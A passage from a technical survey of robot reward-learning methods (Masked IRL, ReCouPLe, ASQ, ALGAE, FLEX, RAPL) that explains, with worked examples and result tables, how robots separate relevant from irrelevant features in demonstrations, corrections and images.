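This gap is narrow when the training data are varied. At the state (1, 0), for example, changing s₂ alone changes the reward, so the penalty is nonzero. The gap matters when both variables stay fixed throughout training, for instance because two irrelevant objects never move. Adding independent noise to all the irrelevant variables at once would close it. In the example, the reward would then change by 0.25 on average, so the penalty would no longer be zero. This would take one extra evaluation of the reward per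 state, compared with 13 for the laptop mask above.

A correct mask also leaves spurious features that the network can compute from relevant variables. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask keeps the gripper's position because the robot needs it to calculate the distance. But a reward for staying on the left side of the table depends only on the gripper's position, so the mask doesn't penalize it. If the person sits in the same chair in every demonstration, being close to them is the same as having the gripper near a fixed point, so the network can learn to reward closeness to them without using their position. Only scenes with the objects in different places can rule out such rewards, and the simulated test used 20 arrangements.

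### Working out what "stay away" refers to

People often leave out part of an instruction. Masked IRL handles this by having another language model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. The comparison comes from ALGAE, an earlier method that uses a language model to extend a robot's list of features.

Suppose the shortest path, B, goes straight over the laptop, and the person demonstrates path A while saying "stay away". Compared with B, path A is farther from the laptop (closeness falls from 0.9 to 0.2), nearer the person (closeness rises from 0.3 to 0.6) and lower over the table (height falls from 0.7 to 0.5). Only the laptop fits the instruction. If the person had said "stay close" while demonstrating the same path, both the person and the table would fit. The robot can therefore narrow down which object the person means by checking which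 distances changed in the direction the words describe.

When several objects fit the demonstration, GPT-5 can return two instructions, and training uses both, so the ambiguity remains. If a demonstration moves away from a laptop and a lamp at the same time, it gives GPT-5 no more evidence about which one matters than it gave the reward network. GPT-5's only advantage is general knowledge about which object people worry about spilling coffee on.

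Hwang and colleagues tested this on instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The six preferences were to stay close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. In 76.4% of cases, the clarified instructions included one with the right meaning. They also measured the masks' precision (the share of variables marked relevant that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant variables that the mask includes). The last two columns apply these averages to a hypothetical instruction with six relevant variables.

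| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Relevant variables missed | Irrelevant variables kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.6 |

Clarification removed more than half of the irrelevant variables. Recall fell slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance, although the paper describes clarification as improving every measure. Even with clear instructions, GPT-4o left one or two irrelevant variables unpenalised. Better models now exist and might make fewer of these errors.

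On preferences not seen in training, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than LC-RL with ambiguous instructions. This comparison changes both the method and the instructions, and the figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run.

### The test on a real arm

For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, two for each combination of 50 preferences and 12 object arrangements. The researchers then tested the rewards on new preferences without further training. With GPT-4o's masks, average regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, compared with 59.4% lower with perfect masks. Errors in the generated masks therefore raised regret by about a third.

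This is better evidence than the simulations, because human movements don't follow a stated preference exactly. But the researchers defined the preferences the experts followed, and they calculated regret by picking the best of a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The test doesn't show how well the method works for someone at home with their own preferences and way of phrasing them.

### Reasons as directions

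ReCouPLe learns a reward from preference queries. With each answer, the person can give a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory into an embedding φ of the same length, and the reward is φ·θ.

The method splits the embedding into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

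φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Suppose a trajectory has the embedding (3, 4), the reason is (1, 0) and the task is (0.6, 0.8). The aligned part, (3, 0), contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the reward, and the residual, (0, 4), contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Suppose also that this trajectory picks up a large red cube, while another, with the embedding (2, 1), picks up a small blue one.

| Trajectory | Aligned reward | Residual reward | Total |
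|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Small blue cube | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

An ordinary preference model uses only the total reward. It predicts with 95% probability that the person prefers the large red cube, so the loss is 0.05 and training has little left to correct. But 80% of the reward difference comes from the residual, which is unrelated to the stated reason. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the aligned reward alone. The predicted probability drops to 65% and the loss rises to 0.44, so training keeps increasing the difference between the aligned rewards.

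A further term limits how much the residual can favour one trajectory over the other. The *equality* variant pushes the two residual rewards to be equal by penalising their squared difference, here 2.4² = 5.76. The *inequality* variant only pushes the difference in aligned rewards to exceed the difference in residual rewards. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8, for a loss of 1.95, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward. Both variants also penalise an aligned reward that exceeds a set share of the total, to keep the entire reward from collapsing into the reason's direction.

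The equality variant can be too strict when a person cares about more than they mention. Suppose someone prefers path A to path C because A keeps the mug upright. Under the true reward, tilt favours A by 1.0, but closeness to the laptop favours C by 0.3. If tilt lies along the reason and the laptop feature lies in the residual, the equality variant penalises the true reward by 0.09, and training can reduce this penalty by giving the laptop less weight. The inequality variant allows the laptop to count, because the tilt difference of 1.0 is already larger than the laptop difference of −0.3.

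### Swapping colours and backgrounds

The main test used the coloured cubes described earlier. The models took camera images as input and were trained on picking and pushing together. After the colour swap, the equality variant scored 0.707 on picking, compared with 0.433 for the inequality variant and 0.167 for the ordinary preference model. The two trajectories in each pair differed in little besides which cube the robot handled, so the equality variant's strict rule about everything else did no harm.

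The background test was less controlled. A simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal, with or without a wall in the way, and the misleading background colours were reversed between the two tasks. The trajectories also differed in many other ways, and the reasons varied from pair to pair. Accuracy with the backgrounds swapped was as follows.

| Method | Push | Push past a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one task | 23% | 11% |
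| Ordinary model, both tasks | 37% | 23% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 71% | 76% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 79% | 90% |

### How much the opposite colours contribute

ReCouPLe's loss does not tie the reason's direction, ψ, to the meaning of the words. The language model is frozen, but the network that embeds trajectories starts with no link between "the cube is larger" and the inputs it describes. If the larger cube is red in every training example, the network can represent redness along ψ and still satisfy every part of the loss.

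The experiments prevent this by varying the colours between tasks while keeping the reason the same. The larger cube was red for picking and pulling but blue for pushing and placing. The aligned reward equals (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/‖ψ‖², so the task affects it only through the single number ψ·θ. If that number has the same sign for picking and pushing, encoding redness along ψ would give the right answers for one task and the wrong answers for the other, while encoding size would work for both. An ordinary model lacks this constraint because it can combine each task's θ with a different colour rule.

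The researchers' other comparisons help to separate the contributions of the method's parts. In one, they trained an ordinary model on several tasks together. In another, adapted from the feature-wise questions of Peng and colleagues, they added a separate loss for the reason but did not restrict the residual. The table gives accuracy after the colour swap, with the last two columns averaged over all four tasks.

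| Method | Picking, images, two tasks | Images, four tasks | Object states, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one task at a time | 16.7% | 32.3% | 80.6% |
| Ordinary model, tasks together | 16.7% | 70.5% | 86.4% |
| Tasks together, plus a reason loss | 29.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 70.7% | 98.5% | 87.8% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 43.3% | 98.5% | 81.9% |

With images and four tasks, accuracy rose by 66 percentage points from the first row of the table to ReCouPLe. Training on the tasks together, without reasons, accounts for 38 of those points. The simple reason loss adds 18, and ReCouPLe's projection adds the last 10. But with two tasks, training them together did not improve picking, and most of the gain came from the projection. With object states and four tasks, the equality variant did barely better than the ordinary model, and the inequality variant did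 worse.

The reasons clearly help in the image tests, but these results don't show that they would work without the opposite colours. Hwang and colleagues don't report testing ReCouPLe on a single task, or on several tasks where the larger cube is always red. The argument from the loss suggests that accuracy would fall a long way in both cases. A robot in someone's home might face this situation, with the lamp beside the laptop in every task. A reward network that already connected words to what they describe might avoid the problem, because "larger" would refer to size from the start.

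### Missing and varied reasons

In the object-state tests, most of the benefit came from the restriction on the residual. Without it, average accuracy on swapped colours fell from 87% to 73% with two tasks and from 88% to 75% with four. The 75% is below the ordinary model's 86%, so using a reason loss without the restriction can be worse than using no reasons. Also removing the limit on the aligned share made little further difference. The researchers didn't report removing that limit alone, so its contribution is unclear.

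ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every answer. With object states and two tasks, the equality variant scored 82% on swapped picking when every answer had a reason and 78% when only a quarter did. An ordinary model trained on the same two tasks scored 60%. The equality variant also gained more from extra data. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised its score from 73% to 91%, while the ordinary model went from 57% to 69%.

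Replacing the single phrase "the cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases raised the equality variant's score from 82% to 87%. Some of the paraphrases named the colour, as in "red cube is larger". With only three runs per condition, the increase may be due to chance, but the method evidently doesn't depend on one fixed wording.

Shared reasons helped a little with a new task. After training on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, the equality variant correctly predicted 66% of preferences for lifting the puck with no wall. The ordinary model got 55% right, not much better than guessing.

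In these simulated tests, programs supplied both the preferences and the reasons. For the cubes, the reason was always the true one. For the puck tasks, a program calculated how much each part of the true reward favoured the chosen trajectory, then picked one part at random as the reason, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. If three parts favoured the trajectory by 2, 1 and 0, the program would cite them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. This allows for people who mention a minor factor, but every reason still refers to a real part of the reward. People can also be vague, or give a plausible reason that had little to do with their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy and burdensome to collect, and suggest that a robot ask for one only when the answer is likely to be informative.

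## Telling an irrelevant feature from a neglected or missing one

A robot that drops irrelevant features too readily will sometimes drop one that the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how harmful such an omission can be. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot's reward leaves out at least one of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to improve an attribute that the reward includes.

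Suppose the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of a one-metre table, and the mug must pass between them. Each centimetre farther from the person brings the mug a centimetre closer to the laptop. A robot that has discarded the laptop feature will carry the mug all the way to the laptop's end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and no feasible gain elsewhere can make up for it. One of their remedies is to let the person keep revising the robot's objective.

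### Attention and weight

Suppose someone demonstrates the coffee delivery ten times. The mug stays level every time, but it passes the laptop at anything from 5 to 50 cm. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have found it hard to watch the laptop while also keeping the mug level. *Robots That Know What to Ask* calls a feature *underspecified* when the demonstrations provide too little information about it. The paper gives each feature two numbers: a weight θ, for how much the person cares about it, and an attention level β, for how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The probability of a demonstration is then

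P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

Only the products of β and θ affect the demonstrations. For closeness to the laptop, four different people might have these values.

| Person | Weight θ | Attention β | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Cares but attends only half as much | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Cares but doesn't attend | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 0 |

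The last two people produce the same distribution of demonstrations, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Ordinary reward inference assumes that people pay equal attention to every feature, so the result is that neither person appears to care about this one.

### From variance to a question

The paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each candidate feature matters for the task. This step is necessary because irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about them wastes the person's time. But GPT-5.2 is prompted to reject a feature if its importance is unclear, so the filter tends to discard too much. A person with an unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from a bowl of fruit, might never be asked about it.

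The robot then calculates the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations. Features that the person attends to should vary little. To find out how little, the researchers simulate demonstrators for each possible subset of attended features, which makes 16 subsets for four features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations and record each feature's variance, separately for demonstrators who attended to the feature and those who didn't. They then fit a chi-squared curve to each group to get the reference distributions.

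Suppose the variance of laptop closeness is typically 0.01 when the demonstrator attends to it and 0.04 otherwise, and that the variance across ten demonstrations follows a scaled chi-squared distribution in both cases. An observed variance of 0.03 is then about 49 times as likely without attention as with it. A variance of about 0.018 is equally likely in both cases.

For each possible set of neglected features, the robot multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed variances and a prior from the language model, then picks the most probable set. This treats the variances as independent, although someone who avoids a lamp beside the laptop will also keep the laptop distance steady. High variance can also mislead the robot, because a person who is happy with any distance of 30 cm or more might pass at 30 cm once and 80 cm the next time while paying full attention. In that case,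 the robot only asks an unnecessary question.

The robot uses a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. The request is meant to raise β for the laptop. If the person cares about the laptop, their new paths should avoid it. If the paths still vary as much as before, the feature's weight is probably near zero.

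Finally, the robot learns the reward from both sets of demonstrations. It assumes low attention to the neglected features and high attention to the rest in the original set, and the reverse in the new set. In the maximum-entropy update, the attention level β multiplies the difference between the demonstrated and predicted feature averages, so the laptop's weight comes mostly from the new demonstrations and the tilt's weight mostly from the original ones.

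### When the scene keeps a feature constant

According to the paper's introduction, the scene itself can also cause underspecification by keeping a feature constant or making it hard to demonstrate, for instance when an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace. ASQ looks for high variance, so it misses these cases.

Suppose the laptop stands in a far corner during teaching, so that closeness to it has a variance of 0.001 whatever the person does. This variance is about 365 times as likely with attention as without it under the reference distributions above, so the robot infers that the person taught the feature carefully and doesn't ask about it. But every alternative path has almost the same closeness to the laptop, so the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about the feature's weight. If the weight starts at zero, it stays near zero, and the robot will ignore the laptop when someone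 moves it to the middle of the table.

Reference distributions from the scene where the person taught would help, because both would then centre on 0.001 and the observed variance would favour neither explanation. The paper describes no step that matches the simulated demonstrations to that scene. Even with such a step, the choice between the explanations would depend on the language model's prior unless the robot had a third category for features that the scene never tested. More demonstrations in the same scene wouldn't help with those features, so the robot would have to ask someone to move the laptop.

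### Tests of targeted demonstrations

The researchers tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with four relevant features: tilt, height above the table, and distance from the laptop and the person. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more demonstrations on request. When one feature was neglected, ASQ did better in all four cases than asking about random features, and came close to a version that was given the neglected feature. It also matched or beat random questions after the researchers added four distractors: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

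Neglecting height above the table did little harm because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too. The harm from losing a feature therefore depends on whether it conflicts with the others, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would suggest. The simulated people also fitted ASQ's assumptions exactly, since they either optimised a feature or ignored it completely.

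Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm by hand to teach it. Before demonstrating, they received a general request, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. For each task, the researchers added three demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured the change in normalised reward. Normalised reward is the true reward of the trajectories that score highest under the learned reward, divided by the range of possible true rewards.

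| Before the demonstrations | Attention weighting | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| General request | no | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | no | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | no | −0.017 |
| Robot names the feature | yes | +0.021 |

The main comparison, between the last row and the first two, was significant (p < 0.001). But without the weighting, naming the feature gave no better result than the other requests, and when the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing which feature to learn from the new demonstrations. The researchers argue that only the named-feature condition justifies the weighting, because in the others nobody has told the person what to attend to.

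People responded to the question but understood it differently. Some showed the robot a safe working distance from the laptop, while others kept as far away as they could. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred that method, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred the general request.

The study did not test whether a robot can tell indifference from neglect. Participants were told that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. The robot also always named the correct feature, so the variance test was not used. The researchers suggest that a future robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. That would separate indifference from neglect more directly, and answering "no" would take a person much less effort than giving three more demonstrations.

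### Asking for comparisons instead

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to ASQ, replaces the extra demonstrations with preference queries. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the weights. This distribution keeps what the demonstrations taught about well-covered features, treats all weights for neglected features as equally plausible, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The robot then picks the queries with the greatest expected information gain, which tend to be about the neglected features.

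In simulation, this starting point gave 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five queries and 11.3% more after ten. But if the robot marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a useful weight and does worse until later answers restore it. Marking a neglected feature as irrelevant could do more lasting harm, because the robot would assign high confidence to a weight near zero and would probably ask few questions about it.

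The researchers also tested the queries with twelve people, using the correct diagnosis. The new starting point and an explanation naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and combining them worked best. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for people who gave demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier Franka study. Overall workload was not significantly lower.

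Focusing on one feature for too long can also lower the reward. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few focused queries and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

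### Features missing from the list

A robot can calculate variance only for the features on its list. The confidence check for pushes can reveal that something is missing, but someone still has to identify the missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the same idea to demonstrations, with the same limitation.

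*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for that job. Its method, ALGAE, finds the best trajectory under the robot's current reward and shows it to GPT-4o alongside the person's demonstration. GPT-4o names one feature that could explain the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot relearns the weights with the new feature, and the process repeats until its behaviour is close enough to the demonstration.

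In an experiment with a simulated arm, the researchers moved the relevant object after training and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best.

| Method | Laptop moved | Person moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from the full state | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o lists all the features at once | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o chooses features and weights | 0.61 | 0.53 |
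| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.53 |

ALGAE's advantage was large for the laptop and absent for the person, although the paper describes it as better across all features. The simulations also used the true features to decide when ALGAE should stop, which a robot in a home couldn't do. Because ALGAE can only add features, a wrongly guessed feature stays in the set. The robot can give it a weight of zero, but only if the demonstrations show that it doesn't matter.

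### Three faults and three edits

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that can also change or remove features. It uses typed corrections to edit the feature list and demonstrations to learn the weights. The paper distinguishes three ways a feature list can be wrong.

| Fault | Example | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | no feature for the laptop | add |
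| At the wrong level of abstraction | a laptop feature, when the person wants coffee kept away from all electronics | generalise |
| Over-specified | a feature for a bowl that doesn't matter | mask |

Suppose the feature list contains only distance from a bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In the *add* step, GPT-4o checks whether the current features can express the correction. They can't, so it proposes distance from the laptop and writes the code for that feature.

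In the *generalise* step, GPT-4o first states the purpose of the correction, such as protecting devices from liquid. It then checks whether each feature could apply to a wider class of objects with the same purpose, and replaces distance from the laptop with distance from electronic objects. In the *mask* step, it assesses whether each feature is still relevant, and FLEX deletes the bowl feature. Deleting a feature is stricter than the training penalty in Masked IRL, which demonstrations can outweigh.

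FLEX adds features first, then generalises, then masks, so it can generalise a feature it has just added and mask features only in their final form. If it generalised before adding, the new laptop feature would stay too narrow until another round.

Generalising can bring back the original problem at the level of object properties. In the experiments, each object has a list of properties, and the laptop and the phone are both "metal" and "electronic". Either property covers both objects, so only GPT-4o's common sense gives a reason to choose "electronic". Testing with a metal fork would reveal whether "metal" had been chosen instead, because the robot would avoid the fork too.

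Masking could also remove a relevant feature because people neglected to mention it. People correct what goes wrong, so if the robot already keeps the mug level, they have no reason to mention tilt. GPT-4o then has to infer from the task that tilt still matters. Because it is prompted for the minimal set of features, it might be more likely to drop one that nobody has mentioned.

### Seven ways to be wrong

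The researchers built seven navigation scenarios on a nine-by-nine grid, one for each combination of the three edits. In the kitchen version, the robot had to avoid hot appliances, and a fridge was a distractor. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists as many features as it can and then masks the irrelevant ones, and with GPT-4o rewriting the whole list from a single prompt. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

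| Edits needed | ALGAE (add only) | Mask only | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add, generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add, mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Generalise, mask | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The single-edit methods were bound to do poorly in scenarios designed to need other edits. The single prompt is a more informative comparison because it could in principle make any edit, yet it scored only 0.64 when it only had to add a feature. Splitting the task into separate steps evidently makes the language model more reliable.

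The right level of abstraction was hardest to find. In every kitchen scenario the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but the expected edit covered only the stove in some and all heat sources in others, so the words alone don't determine how far to generalise. When the researchers tested each step separately in 105 trials, adding went wrong in 8.6%, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one. Some errors would do no harm, and the person could correct others later.

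### Corrections that build up

In the arm experiments, each simulated person gave a series of five corrections while the objects on the table changed. A coffee-carrying robot might go through these stages:

1. The person sees only a bowl and mistakenly says to go near it, so the robot adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears, and the person asks the robot not to spill coffee on it. The robot adds a laptop feature.
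3. The bowl overlaps with the laptop and draws the robot towards it, so the person says to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied.
5. Someone removes the laptop, and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The person objects, and the robot generalises from laptops to electronics.

At stage 4, the robot behaves correctly despite having the wrong representation. The phone is like the lamp beside the laptop, except that this time the person cares about both objects. A robot that waits for a visible mistake will learn about the phone only at stage 5.

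The other two tasks were to keep a lit candle away from flammable objects and a bowling ball away from fragile ones. In all three tasks, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept doing well in both earlier and later stages. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they picked up spurious features and didn't revise the old ones.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), for understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). FLEX's ratings differed significantly from the mask-only method's only for understanding intent (p = 0.031). The study didn't include the single prompt, FLEX's strongest competitor in several of the navigation scenarios.

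The researchers later combined these people's corrections with expert demonstrations on a real Franka arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, while the other methods' performance declined. This shows that FLEX can learn from corrections in ordinary phrasing, but nobody corrected the physical robot while it was learning.

The researchers also assigned the participants preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee off electronics. They expect FLEX to fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone who wants coffee kept away from a work laptop but doesn't mind about an old phone would have to stop the robot from generalising. FLEX also doesn't use what a correction implies about feature weights. "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature the robot already has, so its feature list stays the same and it needs new demonstrations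 to learn how much further away to stay.

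## Irrelevant visual cues in rewards learned from images

A robot can drop an irrelevant bowl from a feature list because the bowl has its own entry, but a camera image has no separate entry for each object. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. The same pixel may show the laptop in one frame, the arm in the next, and the tablecloth after someone bumps the camera, so no fixed relevance mask over the pixels can pick out the laptop.

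Many irrelevant visual cues in a video change as the task progresses. The arm hides more of the background as it reaches forward, and a mug's shadow moves with the mug. Lighting and viewpoint also differ between recordings, so if most of the successful examples come from one sunny morning, brightness predicts success. A network that learns a reward from such videos can use any of these cues.

### Distance to a goal image

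A simple visual reward compares the current camera image o with a photograph g of the finished task:

r(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

where φ is an embedding. Suppose φ outputs two numbers. One is the mug's progress towards its destination, from 0 to 1, and the other is the tablecloth's colour, 0 for white and 1.5 for blue. The goal photograph shows a white cloth, so its embedding is (1, 0).

| Scene | Embedding | Reward |
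|---|---|---|
| White cloth, mug delivered | (1, 0) | 0 |
| White cloth, mug not moved | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Blue cloth, mug delivered | (1, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Blue cloth, mug not moved | (0, 1.5) | −1.8 |
| Blue cloth half hidden by the arm, mug not moved | (0, 0.75) | −1.25 |

A perfect delivery on the blue cloth scores lower than no delivery on the white one, so a system that used this reward to detect success would report a failure. If the cloth stays blue, delivering the mug still scores higher than leaving it alone, but by only 0.3 instead of 1. The last row is worse because the robot can get a higher reward by holding its arm in front of the cloth than by delivering the mug.

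*XIRL* (2022), short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, uses a reward of this kind to learn from videos of differently shaped robots. It trains the embedding by temporal cycle consistency. For a frame in one video, the method finds the most similar frame in a second video, then searches the first video for the frame most similar to that one. Training adjusts the embedding so that the second search returns the original frame. Frames at the same stage of a task get similar embeddings even if they show different robots, so training favors embeddings that don't depend on the robot's body.

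The resulting embedding measures little besides progress. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used this approach as a baseline in a task where a robot had to push objects to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. The reward rose as the objects neared the goal, even when the robot went through the zone. The zone is relevant to the person, but training on the videos alone did not require the network to encode it.

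### Training the embedding on preferences

Tian and colleagues instead use a person's preferences to train the embedding. Their method is RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning). A person ranks three videos from best to worst, and the method treats the best one, i, as an anchor. It assumes that the second-best video, j, is more like the anchor than the worst one, k, and models the answer as

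P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of rewards. Training adjusts the embedding to make the person's rankings more probable.

The distance d comes from optimal transport, the same idea as the Wasserstein distance used for bisimulation. Each frame of a video carries an equal share of weight, and the method finds the cheapest way to match the weight of one video's frames to that of the other's:

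d(i, j) = min_μ Σₜ Σₛ c(φ(oᵢ,ₜ), φ(oⱼ,ₛ)) · μₜₛ

where c is the cost of matching two frames, such as the cosine distance between their embeddings, and μₜₛ is the weight that frame t of one video sends to frame s of the other. Suppose each video has two frames. Matching first to first and second to second costs 0.1 and 0.2, while the crossed matches cost 0.8 and 0.7. Each frame carries a weight of one half, so the straight match costs 0.15 in total and the crossed match 0.75. The distance is therefore 0.15. If the worst video is at a distance of 0.75 from the anchor, the model gives the person's ranking a probability of 65%.

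The embedding stays fixed after this training, and the same calculation supplies the reward. The method matches the robot's video to the closest of ten expert videos, and each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the matching cost. In the example, the two frames' rewards would be −0.05 and −0.10. The matching does not depend on frame order, so a video played backwards would receive the same total reward.

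Unlike SIRL's similarity queries, these rankings cannot show a difference that does not affect this person's reward. And if every highly ranked video had a white tablecloth, the network could fit all the rankings by grouping videos by cloth colour.

### What the simulations compared

Tian and colleagues started from an image network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers. In their main test, a simulated Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A second version added clutter, and the arm had to choose rectangular blocks over cubes, regardless of colour. A program used the true reward to rank the videos within each of 150 sets of three.

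One comparison method was an ordinary preference model, trained on the same 150 rankings to predict reward directly from an image. Others used the optimal-transport reward with embeddings trained without human preferences, including MVP, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and R3M, which learns from first-person videos and their descriptions. The table gives the average rank correlation between learned and true rewards over 100 videos, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column is for a Kuka arm, which did not appear in the training videos.

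| Embedding or model | Franka, two objects | Franka, clutter | Kuka, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary preference model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP, retrained on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Photographs only (ImageNet) | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time with two objects and 65% in clutter, close to policies trained on the true reward. The alternatives rarely exceeded 10%. The methods in the last four rows use the same kind of reward as RAPL, so the embedding must account for the difference. The comparison with the ordinary preference model is less controlled, because RAPL's reward also uses ten expert videos. Still, the ordinary model improved only slightly with 300 rankings, while RAPL reached 45% success with 25.

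Maps of which image regions contributed most to each embedding suggest why. The ordinary model's embedding responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's responded more to the objects and the goal. Like the attention measurements in imitation policies, these maps don't show whether the reward would change if the background did. The clutter test comes closer to showing this, but it used colours as distractions, and the researchers didn't pair a colour with success in training and then reverse the pairing.

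The Kuka test did change one irrelevant cue, the robot's body. A reward that had learned to recognise success from how the Franka arm looks at the end of a push should fail on a different arm. RAPL's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but policies trained on its reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward. In a simpler environment, a reward was learned from videos of a short stick pushing objects. When it was used with a longer stick, success rose from about 60% to 80%, as one would hope, since the longer stick is better suited to the task.

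### Twenty rankings on a real arm

Preference rankings of real robot videos are slow to collect. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. They therefore trained RAPL on 20 rankings per task and used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial ones. They then used these artificial rankings to fine-tune a policy that had learned from 100 demonstrations. Their fine-tuning method updates the policy directly from rankings and needs no simulator.

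The user wanted the arm to pick up a cup by its handle, place a fork in a bowl without touching the tines or dropping it, and hold a bag of crisps by the edge. The table shows the share of 15 trials that the user judged good.

| Policy | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary preference model, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
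| Ordinary preference model, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On average, RAPL matched the hand-labelled rankings with a fifth of the labels. With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts, so the order of the best methods on any single task is uncertain. Unlike the simulations, these tests used real preferences. But they varied only the positions of the objects and robot, not the task's setting, so they show more about how few labels RAPL needs than about how well it would work in a changed setting, such as with a new tablecloth.

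### Rewards that receive only motion

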